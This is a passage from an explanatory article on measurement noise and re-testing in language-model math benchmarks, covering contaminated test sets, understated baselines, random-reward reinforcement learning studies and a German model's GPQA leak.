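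Papers often report the second case as "no significant difference", which readers easily take to mean that the models are equal. The HumanEval comparison found no significant difference, yet B could be nine points better. A model can likewise pass the GSM1k check with a score inflated by two or three points.

To show that two models are practically equal, researchers must first say how large a difference they would ignore. They can claim equality if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is one point and both models score exactly 80%. On MMLU, the interval is about 0.6 points either way, so they can claim equality. On GSM8K, it is 1.8 points either way, so they can't, even though the scores are identical.

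*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this approach to check whether further training has changed a model's safety-related behaviour. Kaplan first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero, to see how large a difference noise can produce. Kaplan sets the margins before the real comparison and, when reporting no change, states how large a change the test could have missed.

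## Which published gains have survived re-testing?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with small "distilled" models trained on R1's written-out solutions. Within months, many teams had trained the distilled models further with reinforcement learning and reported large gains in mathematics. They used different prompts, software and numbers of runs, so their results were hard to compare. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the noise in such tests and also tested the models under a single protocol, with the same software and hardware.

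### One protocol for many models

The table gives average scores for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and six models that other teams made from it. OlympiadBench is a larger set of olympiad problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 71.5% | 84.9% | 52.4% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 75.0% | 85.1% | 53.2% |
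| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 73.0% | 84.1% | 53.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 69.2% | 84.2% | 51.8% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 54.9% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 78.8% | 87.9% | 56.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 76.2% | 87.8% | 55.5% |

Only DeepScaleR improved robustly in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but the largest gain any of their three models made on those tests in the re-test was 3.5 points, and the researchers found no significant improvement. They concluded that II-Thought and FastCuRL had improved on the 2024 AIME but not significantly on the 2025 one, which they read as overfitting to older tests.

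The verdict on DeepScaleR is sound. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and judging by the spread of the individual runs, the difference between two ten-run averages on AIME has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The verdict on FastCuRL is too harsh. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on the 2024 problems and 4.7 on the 2025 ones. The second gain is 2.3 standard errors, which would be significant alone but not after correcting for the nine models compared with this baseline. The 2.9-point drop between the two years is only about one standard error. FastCuRL's gain on the newer problems is therefore unproven, but it may be real. II-Thought's AIME gains are within the noise in both years, but its 8-point gain on AMC is larger than the noise.

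Overfitting shows up more clearly in models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model specialised in mathematics. A method called LIMR raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Another method, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 test and 0.1 on the 2025 test. A smaller gain was expected in 2025 because the problems were harder for the starting model. But if LIMR had improved the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both years, its 2025 score would have been about 14%. The test is small, so some of the shortfall could still be bad luck.

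### Understated baselines

A gain can also vanish because an unsuitable prompt or marking program had lowered the starting model's score. Training may then recover the lost points by teaching the model the expected format:

measured gain = change in problems solved + (points lost to format before training − points lost to format after training)

Suppose a model can solve 65% of a test but scores 50% because of its prompt. A training method that fixes only the format will appear to add 15 points.

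In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with the model developers' official figures and with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested starting model.

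The most surprising of the seven came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to each training problem, and training makes the answers with the correct result more likely and the others less likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the reward for correctness with progressively worse ones. They rewarded the model's own most common answer, then any answer placed in the required box, then a known wrong answer, and finally answers picked by a coin toss. All of these raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, which they measured as 49.4% before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, and two other papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%. The higher baseline changes the results considerably:

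| Reward | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points | 78.5% | 14.2 points |
| Most common answer | 27.1 points | 76.5% | 12.2 points |
| Known wrong answer | 24.1 points | 73.5% | 9.2 points |
| Coin toss | 21.4 points | 70.8% | 6.5 points |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 points | 63.2% | −1.1 points |

The last column mixes two test set-ups. A reader of the analysis on the forum LessWrong objected to this because better testing might also have added 15 points to the trained models, in which case the gains would be as large as reported. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should be re-tested in the same way, but said that as far as they knew the trained models had not been released. The reader came away thinking that the papers' conclusions could still be correct but had too little evidence behind them, and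 I think the reader was right.

Other experiments suggest that the prompt accounts for much of the gain. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team that ran the coin-toss experiment reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as the coin-toss training had added. The trained models had already adapted to the default prompt, so a better prompt would probably have helped them less.

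### Had Qwen2.5 memorised the test?

Coin-toss rewards helped Qwen models but did little for Llama or OLMo 2, and a bad prompt does not explain the difference. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test questions, so they gave models the first part of each question to complete. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the exact remainder of a MATH-500 question about whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power, then solved it correctly. The table shows how often two models completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

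| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when it saw only 60% of their text. The last two tests are newer than the model, and its ability to complete questions disappears on them. This pattern is very hard to explain without contamination. Contamination could also explain why LIMR and Oat-Zero, which both started from this model, gained on the 2024 AIME but not on the 2025 one.

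However, the pattern does not prove that the leak caused the gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model could have seen, with up to 20 steps and built from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. When they rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, its performance collapsed.

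Wu and colleagues take this as proof that the random-reward gains on MATH-500 came from recalled answers. But long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. The gains could also have come from a habit that helps with word problems but not with calculating 35³ inside a fraction. Wu and colleagues also had to change the correct reward to give partial credit for close answers, because the answers have many decimal places and the model almost never matched them exactly.

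### The rival explanation: an existing habit

Shao and colleagues proposed instead that training with random rewards taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B nothing new but made it use its better method, writing Python code, more often. Before any reinforcement learning, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for those without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

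Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can favour one habit over another because of a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far each update can move the probability of a token, typically to 20% up or down. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only downward moves can hit a limit. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both can apply. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that the starting model was more likely to choose.

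This mechanism fits both explanations, because the model is already likely to produce both memorised answers and code. To test the coding habit directly, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The model's score rose by 15.0 points without any training, while that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell by 21.6. When they limited the reward for any boxed answer to answers without Python, it stopped helping. But the reward for known wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score under the same restriction.

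Code probably explains only part of the gain. If answers with code had stayed 60.9% correct, raising the share of answers that used code from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4-point gain. Some of the 15-point gain from the Python sentence may also have come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt, since irrelevant text had a similar effect. However, Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalled answers alone cannot explain. When they put the problems into a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have learned both the questions and the use of code from the same worked solutions.

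### Later tests of the two explanations

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed both accounts. They calculated that the bias from GRPO's limits is too small to teach a model anything useful, and they also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They think strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards do less damage. QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so only the Llama result extends the finding to another developer. Like the earlier studies, theirs relied mainly on MATH-500, so it is hard to rule out that the models had memorised questions.

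In a more informative test, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMo 2 7B from different stages of its development on new synthetic arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K (*Probe with Participation Trophies*). One copy came from early in the second phase of pretraining, which used more mathematics and other selected data. With rewards assigned by coin toss, its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 13.5% to an average of 40.3% across eight runs. Four of those runs reached 59% to 77.5% and produced nearly all of the gain. Among the 12 copies tested from this phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8 points, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

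Random rewards can raise scores on questions that have not leaked, though not reliably. The result does not rule out every form of preparation, because OLMo 2's developers deliberately added GSM8K-style practice problems in that second phase. The model may not have learned to make full use of this benchmark-targeted training until random rewards sometimes helped it do so.

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the training problems matter little. They replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Coin-toss training on these prompts raised one copy's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no measured score exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so it probably became more consistent at something it could already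 do. Mao and colleagues allow that it may only have learned a better way of producing answers.

They also trained two copies of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, even though the earlier copy had written the answers. This counts against the idea that the quality of the answers decides the outcome.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, still treats the cause of Qwen's gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. The evidence for contamination of MATH-500 is very strong, but nobody has measured how many of the 21.4 points came from recalled answers, from the coding habit or from adapting to the prompt. Researchers disagree less about what the gains mean. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*,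 Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

### A leak through a misleading label

The Qwen dispute lasted so long partly because Alibaba has not published the training data. In July 2026, outsiders found a leak in Soofi S within days of its release because they could read its training data. A publicly funded German consortium of research institutes and companies developed the model, which has 31.6 billion parameters and works in German and English. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium announced on July 13 that the model had the best overall scores of any fully open model in both languages.

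The training data included rephrased practice questions meant to teach the model the formats of 25 standard benchmarks. The consortium intended to use only the benchmarks' training questions. But GPQA has no separate training set, and the website Hugging Face stores all of GPQA's test questions under the default label "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so rephrased GPQA test questions went into the training data in English and in machine-translated German. They included questions from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which developers most often report scores.

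This particularly undermined the launch comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which Soofi S had beaten by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The two models have the same architecture, and Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, present Nemotron as the baseline that isolates the effect of their training data. The comparison still measures that effect, but the data contained the test. The leak could account for none, some or all of the 9.6 points, and no published experiment isolates its contribution.

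The consortium documented the error in a revised report by July 24. It removed GPQA from the evaluation, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and found that the ranking did not change. It also searched for other benchmarks with misleading labels and found three, none of which it had used to evaluate Soofi S. It now compares its training data with the test questions directly. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the results, though a test by an outsider would be stronger evidence.

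Nobody noticed the leak during training. The score on the affected GPQA tests rose from 32.3 to 43.4 without a sudden jump, and progress on other tests looked similar. The consortium notes that the leaked questions were a tiny fraction of the training data. That is only mildly reassuring, because a tiny leak raised OLMo-7B's scores, at least at first.

Removing GPQA corrects for the leaked test questions but not for the practice questions from the other benchmarks. The ranking did not change, so the overall lead did not depend on GPQA. Someone would have to give the rival models the same practice and test them again to find out whether the lead depended on the practice questions.

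### Gains that held on new problems

The re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues also confirmed some large gains. The table shows models with 7 billion parameters. Open Reasoner Zero is the Qwen2.5 7B base model after reinforcement learning. The last four models are versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct trained on worked solutions from stronger models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
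|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 30.1% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% | 38.7% |
| s1.1 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% | 48.2% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 20.3% | 18.0% | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| OpenThinker | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| OpenThinker2 | 53.0% | 41.0% | 81.6% | 46.9% |

OpenThinker gained 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero gained about 16 points on both. These gains are many times larger than the noise between runs, and they are just as large on problems that the Qwen2.5 starting models could not complete from memory. OpenThinker2 did much better than OpenThinker on both AIME tests but worse on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Its developers had left the benchmarks where it did worse out of their announcement, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that they chose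 its training data to suit the benchmarks they did report.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning, but the comparison is not quite fair to reinforcement learning. OpenThinker and s1.1 were fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. The small models in the first table had that kind of training before their developers applied reinforcement learning, so the easiest improvements had already been made.

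The two kinds of training also seem to produce different improvements. With one attempt per problem, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points on the 2024 AIME, but with ten attempts its advantage was only 0.2 points. It had mainly become more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally. s1.1's advantage over its starting model grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten, so it could solve problems that the starting model could not. DeepScaleR also beat its starting model with one attempt on the 2025 AIME, but the size of that advantage is uncertain, because it was 4.4 points in this comparison and 8.0 in the main results.

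Generated problems provide cleaner evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model reliable. In the arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also improved, but did not beat the best of 16 untrained attempts.

Mao and colleagues reported even larger gains. They started with a copy of OLMo 2 from the end of its first phase of pretraining, which solved 2.5% of the synthetic problems. After training with correct rewards, four separate runs from that copy scored between 61.5% and 90.5%, an average gain of 79.5 points. The held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the gains are evidence of skill at one type of arithmetic, not at mathematics in general.

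Random rewards gave the same copy only 4.3 points, so nearly all of the improvement depended on telling the model which answers were right. In the original MATH-500 experiment, random rewards had produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained. The ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers routinely test random rewards for comparison and repeat the test on models from several developers.
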